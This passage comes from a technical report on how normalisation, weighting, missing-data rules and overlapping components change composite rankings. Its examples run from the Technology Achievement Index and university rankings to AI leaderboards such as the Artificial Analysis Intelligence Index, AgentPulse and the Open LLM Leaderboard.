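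where V is a variance and E an average. Hold choice *i* at one option and average Y over everything else. Do the same for each of its other options, see how much these averages differ, and divide their variance by the total. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone settled choice *i* and left the rest open.

The total index is

Tᵢ = E[V(Y | all but Xᵢ)] / V(Y).

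This is the share of Y's variance that would remain, on average, if people had settled every choice except *i*. The average is over all the ways of settling the other choices.

A small invented example has two choices with two options each, all equally likely. The entries are average shifts in rank from the official table:

| | Add the components | Multiply them |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 0 | 2 |
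| Equal weights | 2 | 8 |

The mean is 3 and the variance is 9. The two rows average 1 and 5, which have a variance of 4, so the first-order index for the weights is 4/9, or 0.44. The total index uses the variance within each column. The column with 0 and 2 has a variance of 1, and the column with 2 and 8 has a variance of 9. These average 5, so the total index is 5/9, or 0.56. Both indices are the same for the combining rule.

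The gap of 0.11 comes from the interaction between the two choices. Each change alone moves agents by two places, but both together move them by eight, four more than the sum of the separate effects. The first-order index leaves out this extra effect because it belongs to neither choice alone, while the total index for each choice includes it. When the choices don't interact, each choice's first-order and total indices are equal, and the first-order indices add up to 1.

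These indices need more computing than rank intervals do. A common design takes n(k + 2) runs for *k* choices and a base sample of *n*. Small samples can also produce estimates that contradict theory. In the COINr manual's example, the weights have a first-order index of 0.23 and a total index of 0.17, though in theory the total can't be lower. The first-order estimate is imprecise, with an error range of 0.12 to 0.34.

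### The Technology Achievement Index

Nardo and Saisana's group, which included Saltelli and Tarantola, tested the Technology Achievement Index in two versions. In the first, they compared the 23 top-ranked countries, all of which had complete data, and varied five things:

- the normalisation, with three options: rescaling by the range of the data, standardising, or using the raw figures
- which of the eight components to leave out, if any, with an equal chance for each of the nine options
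- the combining rule, with the same three options as in the OECD handbook's table
- the weighting method, which was the points budget, the paired comparisons, or the weights that suited each country best, with every weight between 5% and 30%
- which of the 20 panel members' weights to use

Estimating the indices took 2*n*(*k* + 1) runs, where *k* is the number of inputs and *n* ranged from the hundreds to about a thousand. There were six inputs because the program also drew a setting for missing data, so each analysis needed about 1,400 to 14,000 runs.

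Countries at the top and bottom, such as Finland in first place and Slovenia in 23rd, had fairly firm ranks, while those in the middle moved most. Leaders were still distinguishable from laggards, but sorting countries by median rank often gave a different order from the official one. The average country shifted by almost three places, and the average shift reached nine in some runs with the pairwise rule. The researchers concluded that if their options reflected real disagreement among experts, the index was not a robust measure of technology achievement.

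For the average shift in rank, the sensitivity indices were:

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Combining rule | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Component left out | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Panel member | 0.068 | 0.402 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Normalisation | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Sum | 0.499 | 1.597 |

The combining rule had the largest effect on its own, accounting for about a quarter of the variance. The first-order indices, which measure each choice's effect on its own, add up to only half the variance, so the other half came from interactions between choices. The weighting method accounted for 4% on its own and a third when its interactions are included. Some of that interaction follows from the design. In runs that give each country its own best weights, it makes no difference which panel member's weights the computer picks, so the effect of the panel member necessarily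 depends on the weighting method.

The Netherlands is an example of an interaction. It did well under the multiplying rule with weights from the points budget, but badly under the pairwise rule with weights from paired comparisons. Leaving out royalties hurt it under every rule.

Normalisation, by contrast, hardly mattered, with a total sensitivity index of 0.008. The OECD handbook says that an analyst can fix a choice without affecting the result only if this index is zero, but 0.008 is close enough for most purposes.

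In the second version, Nardo and colleagues included all 72 countries and assumed that everyone had agreed to add the components, as the UN does. Settling on one rule removed much of the uncertainty in the ranking. How they filled in missing data made little difference, and most of the remaining spread came from choices such as the weighting and which component to leave out. But the simulation gave no reason to prefer adding, because the researchers had assumed agreement on it.

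Normalisation sometimes matters more than the other choices. In the COINr manual's example it was the dominant choice, with a first-order index of 0.54, probably because one option replaced scores with ranks. It also dominated the Knowledge Economy Index, along with missing data, while the weighting and the omitted component had little effect. Three features of the Knowledge Economy Index analysis help explain this result. Leaving out one of 116 components changes much less than leaving out one of eight, the analysts tried only two weighting methods, and they divided up the variance of the countries' scores, which a new normalisation can change a lot without changing the ranking. A sensitivity index depends on the options the analyst tried, so it doesn't carry over to another leaderboard.

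### Tests of university rankings

The Joint Research Centre also tested two university rankings. In *Higher Education Rankings*, Saisana and D'Hombres (2008) used the 2007 editions of the Shanghai ranking, which measures research through prizes, citations and papers, and the *Times Higher Education Supplement* (THES) ranking, which gives half its weight to surveys of academics and recruiters. Each ranking has six components. The researchers compared the 88 universities in both the Shanghai top 100 and the THES top 200, and ranked them from 1 to 88.

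They left out one component or none, which gives seven options. They used the published weights, equal weights, weights from a statistical technique called factor analysis, or the weights that suited each university best. They combined the components by adding, by multiplying, or by awarding points for the rank on each component. The weights that suited each university best worked only with adding, so they ran 7 × (3 × 3 + 1) = 70 combinations for each ranking.

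| | Shanghai | THES |
|---|---|---|
| Universities with a 90% rank interval of 13 places or fewer | 31 | 10 |
| Universities with an interval of 14 to 21 places | 5 | 19 |
| Universities with an interval of 22 places or more | 52 | 59 |
| Universities whose median rank is more than 13 places from the published one | 6 | 10 |
| With equal weights only: half the universities move by at most | 2 places | 6 places |
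| With equal weights only: the most affected tenth move by at least | 8 places | 17 places |

Harvard and Berkeley were in Shanghai's top five in all 70 runs, and the other three official members, Cambridge, Stanford and MIT, were there in at least 81%. The THES top five varied more. Harvard was always in it, but Yale, officially joint second, was there in only 36% of runs. MIT, officially 10th, had an interval of 2 to 25. In both rankings, the interval was too wide for the exact rank to mean much for more than half of the 88 universities.

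Equal weights changed the Shanghai ranking much less than the THES one. One reason is that Shanghai's published weights are all either 10% or 20%, so they were already close to equal, while THES gives 40% to its survey of academics. Shanghai's components are also more strongly correlated with one another. The heaviest component didn't always affect the ranking most. When Saisana and D'Hombres dropped a single THES component and changed nothing else, dropping the staff-to-student ratio, which has 20% of the weight, moved half of the universities by up to 8 places. Dropping the survey of academics moved half of them by up to 7.5, though it moved the most affected tenth further.

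A single interval can cover two separate clusters of ranks. The University of Michigan, officially 20th in the Shanghai ranking, had an interval of 11 to 70. It ranked between 11th and 30th in 63% of runs and between 66th and 70th in another 20%, but rarely in between. The multiplying rule is probably the cause, because it sharply lowers the score of any university with a zero on one component, and some universities in the group scored zero for staff with Nobel prizes or Fields medals. The rule would do the same to an AI agent that solved none of the problems on one small, hard test. When ranks form two clusters like this, the average describes neither, so it is worth finding out which choice separates them.

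Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011), in *Rickety numbers*, repeated the exercise on much longer lists. They concluded that comparisons between universities or countries were unsound, but that those between whole regions, such as Europe and the United States, were more robust. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Fallacies of rankings and ratings*, give some of the figures. The published rank was outside the 99% confidence interval around the university's median simulated rank for 54 of 503 universities in the Shanghai ranking and 250 of 400 in the THES ranking. Because the interval describes the median, a rank outside it is untypical but still possible. MIT was ninth in the 2008 THES ranking, but only 13% of simulations put it between 6th and 10th.

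### What no simulation can settle

These numbers measure how much a ranking depends on its makers' choices, not which choices are right. The median of all the runs can't settle that either, so it isn't necessarily the true rank. Saisana and D'Hombres describe the median as an unbiased summary, provided that their 70 combinations represent the range of reasonable methods, which no data can confirm. Only 21 of the 70 runs used the published weights, and 60 left out one of the six components, because leaving nothing out was only one option in seven. Ten of the THES runs dropped the survey of academics. Somebody who thinks academics are the best judges of a university would discard those ten, and might get quite different intervals.

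The opposite problem is testing too narrow a range of options. If A's developer let each weight vary by only 10% around 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2, A would beat B in every run, and the developer could truthfully announce that the ranking had passed a robustness test. Even careful tests leave out some sources of uncertainty. Nardo and colleagues did not model errors in the data, because the UN index came without standard errors. Saisana and D'Hombres could not vary the normalisation, because the two rankings publish only rescaled scores. AI leaderboards that publish only a composite score allow even less testing, since outsiders can't reweight components they can't see.

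## Overlapping metrics and rescaling change what a weight does

A component's weight sets how much a point on it counts relative to a point on the others. Its influence on the ranking also depends on how widely agents' scores vary on it, so a weight of 50% doesn't by itself give a component half of the influence. If every agent gets about the same score on a test, that test can hardly affect their order, whatever its weight.

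Suppose a leaderboard averages coding and research scores, each with a weight of 50%, and the two are uncorrelated. The scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on coding and 5 on research. The variance of the composite is

(0.5 × 20)² + (0.5 × 5)² = 100 + 6.25 = 106.25.

Coding supplies 100 / 106.25 of the composite's variance, or about 94%, and research supplies 6%. An agent gains 10 points for being one standard deviation above average in coding, but only 2.5 for being one standard deviation above average in research. To give the two equal influence, the leaderboard would have to weight coding at 20% and research at 80%, since 0.2 × 20 = 0.8 × 5.

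### Measuring influence

The 94% is coding's effective weight. For component *i* of a composite *y*, the formula is

eᵢ = cov(wᵢxᵢ, y) / V(y),

where cov is a covariance and V a variance. Effective weights always add up to 1. When components correlate, each one also gets credit for half of the variance it shares with each of the others. The formula can even produce a negative number, if a component runs strongly against the rest of the composite.

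Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, object to effective weights partly because of those negative values, since a negative share of variance makes no sense. They use the correlation ratio instead, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

ηᵢ² = V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y).

This is the first-order sensitivity index from the previous section, with a component in place of a construction choice. One can estimate it by plotting the composite against the component, fitting a smooth curve, and dividing the variance of the curve by the variance of the composite. If the curve is a straight line, the result is the squared correlation between the component and the composite.

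Their example is a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with equal weights. First suppose that the three are uncorrelated and that publications have a variance of 7 while the others have a variance of 1. Publications then have a correlation ratio of 7/9, or 0.78. (The paper gives 1/63 for the other two, which must be a slip. The formula gives 1/9 each, and the ratios of uncorrelated components have to add up to 1.)

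The dean can fix this by standardising the three measures, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. But now suppose that teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to either:

| | Stated weight | Effective weight | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 33% | 23% | 0.23 |
| Teaching | 33% | 39% | 0.66 |
| Administration | 33% | 39% | 0.66 |

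Publications count for about a third as much as teaching when measured by the correlation ratio. The ratios add up to more than 1 because the variation that teaching and administration share is counted in both.

Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six real indices: the 2009 and 2010 Human Development Indices, the Shanghai and THES university rankings, the Index of African Governance and the Sustainable Society Index. Stated weights rarely matched the correlation ratios and were often far from them. The relationship between a component and its index was often curved, so a simple correlation would have mismeasured it.

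In most of these cases the makers couldn't have fixed the mismatch by choosing better weights. Suppose two standardised components have a correlation of 0.9, and the maker wants the first to be twice as important as the second. Even with all the weight on the first, the second has a correlation ratio of 0.81, compared with 1 for the first, because the two are so closely correlated. No weights between 0 and 1 can lower it further relative to the first, so the maker would have to change the components or stop averaging them.

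If agents barely differ on some component, perhaps it shouldn't do much to separate them. Using a weight purely as an exchange rate between components is reasonable when a point means something definite, such as one more task in a hundred completed. But people usually read weights as importance, so listing "safety, 25%" on a leaderboard can lead readers to think that safety decides a quarter of the ranking.

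### Rescaling is another way of setting weights

The lead on one benchmark needed to offset a lead on another also depends on how the scores are normalised. The Intelligence Index converts AA-Briefcase Elo ratings by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo therefore becomes 0.05, which at a weight of 15% adds 0.75 points on the index's 100-point scale. A lead of five percentage points on FrontierCode, or fifteen on GDP.pdf, adds the same amount.

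If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, 100 Elo would be worth 1.5 index points, as if AA-Briefcase's weight had doubled and the others had stayed the same, but the published weight would still be 15%. Subtracting 500 lowers every model equally, so it doesn't change their order, except that any model rated below 500 gets zero.

One clear advantage of a fixed range is that a new agent doesn't change how much each point counts. Many composite indices instead use the range of the data, so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest 1. If agents score between 60 and 80 on a test and a new agent scores zero, the range grows from 20 points to 80, and each point counts a quarter as much as before. This can make two agents at the top of the ranking trade places. Standardising has a similar weakness, since every new agent changes the mean and the standard deviation, and it works poorly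 when a few scores are extreme. Artificial Analysis avoids these problems by fixing the range in advance, though its methodology allows for updating it as models improve.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how little the published weights reveal about a particular lead. In September 2026, on version 4.3 of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 and GPT-5.6 Sol 47. Artificial Analysis gave enough component scores to rebuild most of the difference:

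| Component | Weight in v4.3 | Astra's advantage | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 5% | 41 percentage points | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 percentage points | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about 90 Elo | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 9 percentage points | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 4 percentage points | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 percentage points | 0.4 |

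(The AA-Briefcase row assumes that version 4.3 used the current conversion.) These rows add up to 5.9 of the 6 points. The component with the largest weight contributed a ninth of the lead, while avoiding hallucination, which has a third of that weight, contributed more than a third of the lead. Sol's hallucination rate was 92% and Astra's was 51%, a far bigger gap than on any other component.

AgentPulse, which mixes benchmarks with popularity data, has hidden weights of this kind in several of its formulas. Gao and colleagues found that the average tone of posts about an agent usually falls between −0.2 and 0.2, so they multiply it by 2.5 and add 0.5 to spread it over the range from 0 to 1. They take the logarithm of GitHub stars and divide it by 5.5. Sentiment has a weight of 20% in the composite, and stars have 10%. Improving the average tone by 0.1 adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, while multiplying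 the number of stars by ten adds 0.25 × 0.40 / 5.5 = 0.018. Raising the tone by 0.1 therefore adds as much as multiplying the stars by 560, even though the weight on sentiment is only twice the weight on stars.

### What to do with a missing score

A rule for filling in missing scores also acts as a weighting. AgentPulse assigns a neutral 0.5 for missing benchmarks, which lowers an agent's score little, but it assigns zero for adoption it cannot observe, which lowers the scores of closed products a lot. Among the 11 agents with a score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Devin ranked third on the benchmark and ninth on the composite. OpenAI Codex fell from second to fourth.

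Here is how Codex compares with Claude Code under the published rule and three others:

| Rule for Codex's missing adoption score | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, as published | 0.464 | 0.602 |
| Neutral 0.5, as for missing benchmarks | 0.589 | 0.602 |
| Leave adoption out for Codex and scale up its other weights | 0.619 | 0.602 |
| Leave adoption out for both | 0.619 | 0.680 |

The third rule puts Codex ahead. It is a common way to handle gaps, but it isn't neutral either, because it scores Claude Code, but not Codex, on a factor where Claude Code got only 0.368. The fourth rule compares the two on the same factors and puts Claude Code comfortably ahead.

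AgentPulse also averages whichever of five benchmark scores an agent has published, and this average makes up 35% of the composite. A test therefore counts for the full 35% if it is the agent's only published score, but 7% if the agent has published all five.

Benchmarks have the largest weight in the composite, 35%, but across the 11 agents the composite had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with scores on SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark. The missing adoption data probably contributes to this. Removing the adoption factor raised the correlation to 0.57, and ranking by the benchmark factor alone gave 0.95. Gao and colleagues warn that these 11 agents are unrepresentative because they include an unusual number of strong closed products, whose adoption score is zero.

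### Counting one ability twice

Two components that measure nearly the same thing act as one component with their combined weight. AgentPulse has a moderate case of this. Its adoption and project-health factors have a rank correlation of 0.61 over all 50 agents, and Gao and colleagues expected this, since both reflect how well an open-source project is doing. They published the correlations between all four factors, so an outsider can estimate each factor's influence. The estimate below assumes that the factors have equal spread and treats their rank correlations as ordinary ones:

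| Factor | Stated weight | Effective weight | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 35% | 42% | 0.59 |
| Adoption | 25% | 20% | 0.27 |
| Sentiment | 20% | 13% | 0.16 |
| Project health | 20% | 25% | 0.66 |

Project health comes out most closely tied to the composite because it correlates positively with the other three factors. Sentiment has the same stated weight but much less influence, partly because widely used agents attract more complaints. The factors' real spreads are unequal. Many agents have a placeholder benchmark score of 0.5, which probably narrows the spread of benchmark scores, so benchmarks likely have less influence than the table shows.

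The most detailed study of overlap concerns language models that answer test questions, not agents. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the scores of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a retired Hugging Face ranking that averaged six tests: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (mixed reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects).

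They measured overlap by effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions the scores vary in:

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each test and a column for each model, and subtract each test's average.
2. Find the combination of tests along which the models differ most, then the unrelated combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.
3. Let λᵢ be the share of the total variance along direction *i*. The effective dimensionality is 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

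The effective number of independent directions is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each direction's share of the variance. It is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and 6 if six directions each have a sixth of the variance. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the first direction had 75.6% of the variance, and the effective number for the six published scores was 1.66.

BBH and MMLU-Pro overlapped most, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Two standardised tests with a correlation of ρ have an effective dimensionality of 2 / (1 + ρ²), which is 1.04 when ρ is 0.96. The leaderboard gave each test a sixth of the weight, so together they put a third of the composite's weight on nearly a single signal.

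Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, so by this measure the test was redundant. The ranking without it had a Kendall's tau of 0.946 with the original, which means that about 2.7% of pairs, or roughly 280,000, changed order. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

Dropping a redundant test can replace the leader, partly because it also reweights the other tests. Each of the five remaining tests went from a sixth of the composite to a fifth, and the signal that BBH and MMLU-Pro share fell from a third to a fifth. Also, the 0.96 describes all 4,576 models, including many weak ones, and the tests disagree more at the top. When Sha and Zhao recomputed the effective dimensionality for groups of 500 models with similar composite scores, it was 1.40 among fairly strong models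 and 2.52 among the very strongest. People who compare the top few models on a leaderboard therefore have more independent information than the overall 1.7 suggests.

Larger cuts had larger effects. Sha and Zhao kept only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which they picked because these overlap least. This gave a tau of 0.837 and left five of the original top ten in place. Across all subsets of four tests, tau with the full ranking ranged from 0.764 to 0.943. They conclude that the choice of tests matters more than the choice of weights, but they don't quite establish this, because for random weightings they report how often the leader changed instead of tau.

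Effective dimensionality depends on which models are in the table. Tests with widely scattered scores also count for more, as they do in a composite, because step 1 centres the scores without equalising their spread. Sha and Zhao describe effective dimensionality as a way to screen for redundancy, not a count of abilities. They estimate that it is about twice too high for pass/fail tables. For SWE-bench Verified, with 134 agents and 500 tasks, it was 7.9 before correction and about 4 after.

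They also examined the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well a model calls software tools, a basic skill for agents. Its 20 categories fell into seven groups. Six categories formed a group on calling several functions, and another three formed a group on simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript. An equal-weight average of all 20 would put 30% of the weight on the first group and 15% on the second, because the designers divided the first skill into more categories.

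### A ceiling on what one score can represent

Overlap wastes a component, but at least the composite represents both tests well. When two components pull in opposite directions, no composite can represent both. Sha and Zhao prove that if two tests have a correlation of ρ, a weighted average of them can't have a correlation above

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

with both at once. The result has a short proof. Standardise the two tests as s₁ and s₂, standardise the composite as *c*, and let r₁ and r₂ be its correlations with them.

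1. Since everything has a variance of 1, r₁ + r₂ equals the covariance of *c* with s₁ + s₂.
2. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *c* is 1, and that of s₁ + s₂ is √(2 + 2ρ).
3. So r₁ + r₂ ≤ √(2 + 2ρ), and the average of r₁ and r₂ is at most half of that, which is √((1 + ρ) / 2).
4. The smaller of two numbers can't exceed their average, so it can't exceed this ceiling either.
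5. When *c* is the equally weighted average, r₁ and r₂ both equal the ceiling, so the ceiling is attainable.

The first four steps don't require *c* to be an average of the two tests, so the ceiling also applies to a composite with ten other components, or to one that multiplies scores instead of adding them. Geometrically, if two tests point in directions separated by some angle, the best possible composite points halfway between them.

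| Correlation between the two tests | Highest correlation a composite can have with both |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.64 | 0.42 |

Sha and Zhao emphasise the last row, where MATH and MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, so no composite could have a correlation above 0.42 with both. But that figure comes from the 188 models with detailed public scores, a subset that over-represents well-known models. Over all 4,576 models the correlation was about +0.5, which raises the limit to 0.87. Model size explains much of the reversal, because larger models tend to do better on both tests. Among the 188 models, a negative correlation remained even after adjusting for size, perhaps because of how those models were chosen or trained.

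The 0.42 ceiling is also an approximation, because the theorem concerns ordinary correlations and the published −0.64 and +0.5 are rank correlations. The ceiling is also based on giving the two tests equal importance. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics can put most of the weight on MATH and get a composite that tracks it closely but matches MuSR poorly.

### The Intelligence Index from v4.0 to v5

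Artificial Analysis revised its index several times in 2026, which gives a real case of components, weights and scales changing under the same models. Version 4.0 gave 25% to each of four categories. The weights since then were:

| Component | v4.1 (June) | v4.2 (September) | v4.3 (September) | v5 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2, office tasks | 20% | 10% | 10% | |
| AA-Briefcase | | 15% | 15% | 15% |
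| τ³-Banking, a simulated bank's customer service | 14% | 5% | | |
| AutomationBench-AA | | | 5% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | 16% | 10% | 10%, new version | 10% |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 8% | 10% | 10% | |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | | | | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | | | | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 10% | 10%, refined version |
| GPQA | 6% | | | |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% | 10% | 10%, new version |
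| AA-Omniscience | 12% | 15% | 15% | 15%, revised questions |
| GDP.pdf | | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| AA-LCR, questions on long documents | 6% | 5% | 5% | |

The first revision changed the order of some models. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists scores on v4.0 from April, and the June announcement by Artificial Analysis lists scores for the same models on v4.1:

| Model | v4.0 | v4.1 | Change |
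|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | −8 |

DeepSeek went from two points behind Kimi and MiMo to slightly ahead of both. Between the two versions, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of the agent category from 25% to 34% and cut the weight of the general category to 18%. It also replaced three tests with newer versions, removed a fourth, and reset the Elo scale on GDPval-AA so that human experts score 1000. Any of these changes could have moved DeepSeek ahead.

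The choice of grader also affects scores. In August, Artificial Analysis switched three of its tests to a newer grading model and updated τ³-Banking without changing the weights. Most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7.

The change from v4.2 to v4.3 comes closest to isolating the effect of the component tests, because Artificial Analysis kept all the weights and swapped two tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced version 2.1, and AutomationBench-AA replaced τ³-Banking, which together affected 15% of the index. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on v4.2, and Astra was 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. On v4.3, Astra tied Fable at 53 and was 6 points ahead of Sol. Earlier, at Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis had called its performance on the index "similar" to Sol's, in a passage that OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis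 benchmarks* reproduced. Within weeks, Astra went from about level with Sol, its predecessor, to 6 points ahead, apparently without any change to either model.

Even the step from v4.2 to v4.3 isn't a perfectly controlled comparison, because Artificial Analysis also changed the control code for Terminal-Bench and the way it sends page images for GDP.pdf. Astra's GDP.pdf score fell from 33.2% to 31%, although the test and its weight stayed the same.

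Version 5 changed much more. Tests that carried over unchanged kept 35% of the total weight, and tests with new or revised questions kept another 35%. The remaining 30% moved from GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and GDP.pdf to FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 on v4.3 to 57 on v5. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, fell from 44, according to a post by Artificial Analysis, to 32. The gap between them grew from 9 points to 25.

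The two new tests account for at least 9.6 index points of the current gap between Astra and GLM-5.3. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra scored 63% and the best downloadable model at the time of the release scored 13%, so GLM-5.3 scored 13% or less. At a weight of 15%, that difference adds at least 7.5 points to the gap. By the same reasoning, FrontierCode adds at least 2.1 more, since Astra scored 42% and Artificial Analysis reports no open model above 28%. How much the new tests increased the gap also depends on how far apart the two models were on the tests that lost that 30% of the weight, and the announcements don't list those scores.

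Even with every component score, the effect of the new weights could not be cleanly separated from the effect of the new tests. FrontierCode had no weight in v4.3 and SciCode has none in v5, so for them the change of weight is also a change of component. When a component stays in the index but gets harder, the split depends on which change is calculated first. Suppose a harder version of a test lowers a model's score from 80 to 40, while the test's weight rises from 10% to 20%. The test contributes 8 index points both before and after. Changing the weight first adds 8 points, and the harder test then takes away 8. Changing the test first takes away 4 points, and the new weight then adds 4. The effect of the weight is therefore either 8 points or 4, and neither order is more correct. Economists have the same problem when they divide a change in spending between prices and quantities.

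No revision since v4.0 changed only the weights, so the published totals never show the effect of reweighting separately. Anyone with the component scores for one version can apply another version's weights to the tests the two versions share, but the result covers only those tests. Raschka's gallery of language models shows v4.3.2 and v5.0 scores on separate cards, with a warning that scores from different versions may differ because of changes in the tests as well as in the models.

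One proposed solution puts all the versions on one scale. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score on the index had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, although the models had clearly improved. His alternative borrows from the SAT, the American university entrance exam, which keeps scores comparable from year to year by estimating each question's difficulty. He holds the ratings of old models fixed and estimates each new test's difficulty from how those models do on it. Artificial Analysis launched its own continuous measure, the Progress Index, alongside v5.

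Giving each test a single difficulty rating works well if new tests are just harder versions of old ones. Harder versions should lower every model's score, but v5 raised Astra's by 4 points and lowered GLM-5.3's by 12. The new tests measure different abilities, or the same abilities in different proportions, which a single rating per test can't capture.

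## How often rankings have flipped in published tests

Published tests differ widely in how much changing the weights affects AI rankings. When Sha and Zhao drew random weights for a leaderboard of language models, its leader lost first place in 38% of the draws. Developers of several agent benchmarks changed their own weights and saw at most two adjacent entries swap places. In one agent competition, more than half of the alternative scoring rules produced a different winner.

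The tests also changed the weights by very different amounts. To compare these changes, we count the percentage points of weight that move from some components to others, which is half the L1 distance between the old and new weights. For example, raising one weight from 25% to 35% and shrinking the others to make room moves ten points.

### Random weights on a crowded leaderboard

Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of random weights for the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard and checked whether the model that leads with equal weights stayed first. They drew the weights from Dirichlet distributions with several values of α.

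| α | Weight that changes hands, on average | Draws in which the leader changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 points | 12% |
| 5 | 16 points | 19% |
| 1 | 33 points | 38% |
| 0.1 | 67 points | 63% |

The middle column is calculated from the Dirichlet formula and isn't in the paper. It helps show that the leader loses about one more draw in a hundred for each extra point of weight moved.

The last row is an extreme case. At α = 0.1, about 91% of draws put more than half of the weight on a single test, so the row comes close to measuring how often the leader is the best model on one test. The leader with equal weights usually isn't the best on any given test, and it came 441st on MATH, the mathematics test.

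At α = 1, 23 models reached first place. The equal-weight leader ranked first in 62% of the draws, and the other 22 shared the remaining 38%, less than 2% each on average. So if all weightings are equally likely, the official leader was still by far the most likely to come first. Sha and Zhao call the top spot "a weighting convention", which is fair at α = 1 but a bit strong at α = 10, where the leader stays first in seven draws out of eight.

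### Moving each weight by ten points

Gao and colleagues ran a gentler test on AgentPulse, their composite of benchmarks, adoption, sentiment and project health. They changed each of the four weights by ten points in turn, adjusted the other three in proportion, and ranked their 50 agents again. They report that no agent moved more than one place. The paper prints results for only five agents, and only for the weight increases. In half of those 20 results, the agent moved one place.

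A one-place shift matters when it changes which agent ranks first. Claude Code leads AgentPulse's coding category with 0.602, followed by Cline with 0.585. Claude Code scores higher on benchmarks and Cline on adoption. The paper doesn't print their project-health scores, but they can be calculated from the composites. With those scores, raising the weight on adoption from 25% to 35% gives Cline 0.581 and Claude Code 0.571. Raising it by about six percentage points is enough for a tie. The paper's results for this test show Cline gaining a place but Claude Code's rank unchanged. Either Claude Code passed a third agent at the same time or one of the figures is slightly off.

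Removing adoption altogether, the change that raised the composite's correlation with SWE-bench Verified from 0.03 to 0.57, is bigger, since it moves 25 points.

Elsewhere in the paper, Gao and colleagues give a correlation of 0.25 for what looks like the same comparison as the 0.03. The 0.03 is the composite's correlation with the agents' success rates on SWE-bench Verified, while the 0.25 is its correlation with a ranking by AgentPulse's benchmark factor, which averages up to five benchmarks. The success rates and the benchmark-factor ranking have a correlation of 0.95, which is far enough from 1 for both figures to be correct.

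With 11 agents, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.62 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so neither figure is significant, even the 0.57. The changes in rank are more useful. Ranking by the benchmark factor alone, which moves 65 points of weight, reverses 22 of the 55 pairs and shifts 9 of the 11 agents by at least two places. AgentPulse's order is therefore stable under ten-point changes in weight but not under large ones.

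### Grading the same work in several ways

Four other benchmarks combine different grades for the same piece of work, and their makers report orders that hardly change.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in the same agent program on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a merger model in a spreadsheet. Bankers wrote a checklist of pass-or-fail criteria for each task, about 150 on average, and weighted each criterion 1, 3, 5 or 10 by importance. An agent's score on a task is the weighted share of criteria it passes.

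They tested these weights in two ways. First they replaced the 1/3/5/10 scale with a flat one, a milder one (1/2/4/6) and a steeper one (1/9/25/100). Then they sorted the criteria into six categories, such as technical correctness and presentation, and tripled the weight of one category at a time. Tripling a category's weight raises its share of the total by at most 27 percentage points, whatever its share was to begin with.

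GPT-5.4 came first in all nine tests. The only change was that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 swapped third and fourth place in five of them. Their official scores are 53.6% and 53.2%, and a model's score typically varies by one or two points between runs, so it would be reasonable to call them tied. Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher than GPT-5.4 on presentation and on risk and compliance, so some weights would put it first, but they would have to be more lopsided than any that Lau and colleagues tried.

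Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, gave 13 language models 800 financial questions and 247 tools for looking up data. They graded each attempt on nine metrics, from whether the model called the right tools to whether the final answer was correct, and averaged the nine with equal weights for the official ranking. They then recomputed the ranking after dropping each metric in turn, after regrouping the metrics so that the groups counted equally, and after replacing the average with the median. Each change swapped at most one pair of neighbouring models, and the top three never changed.

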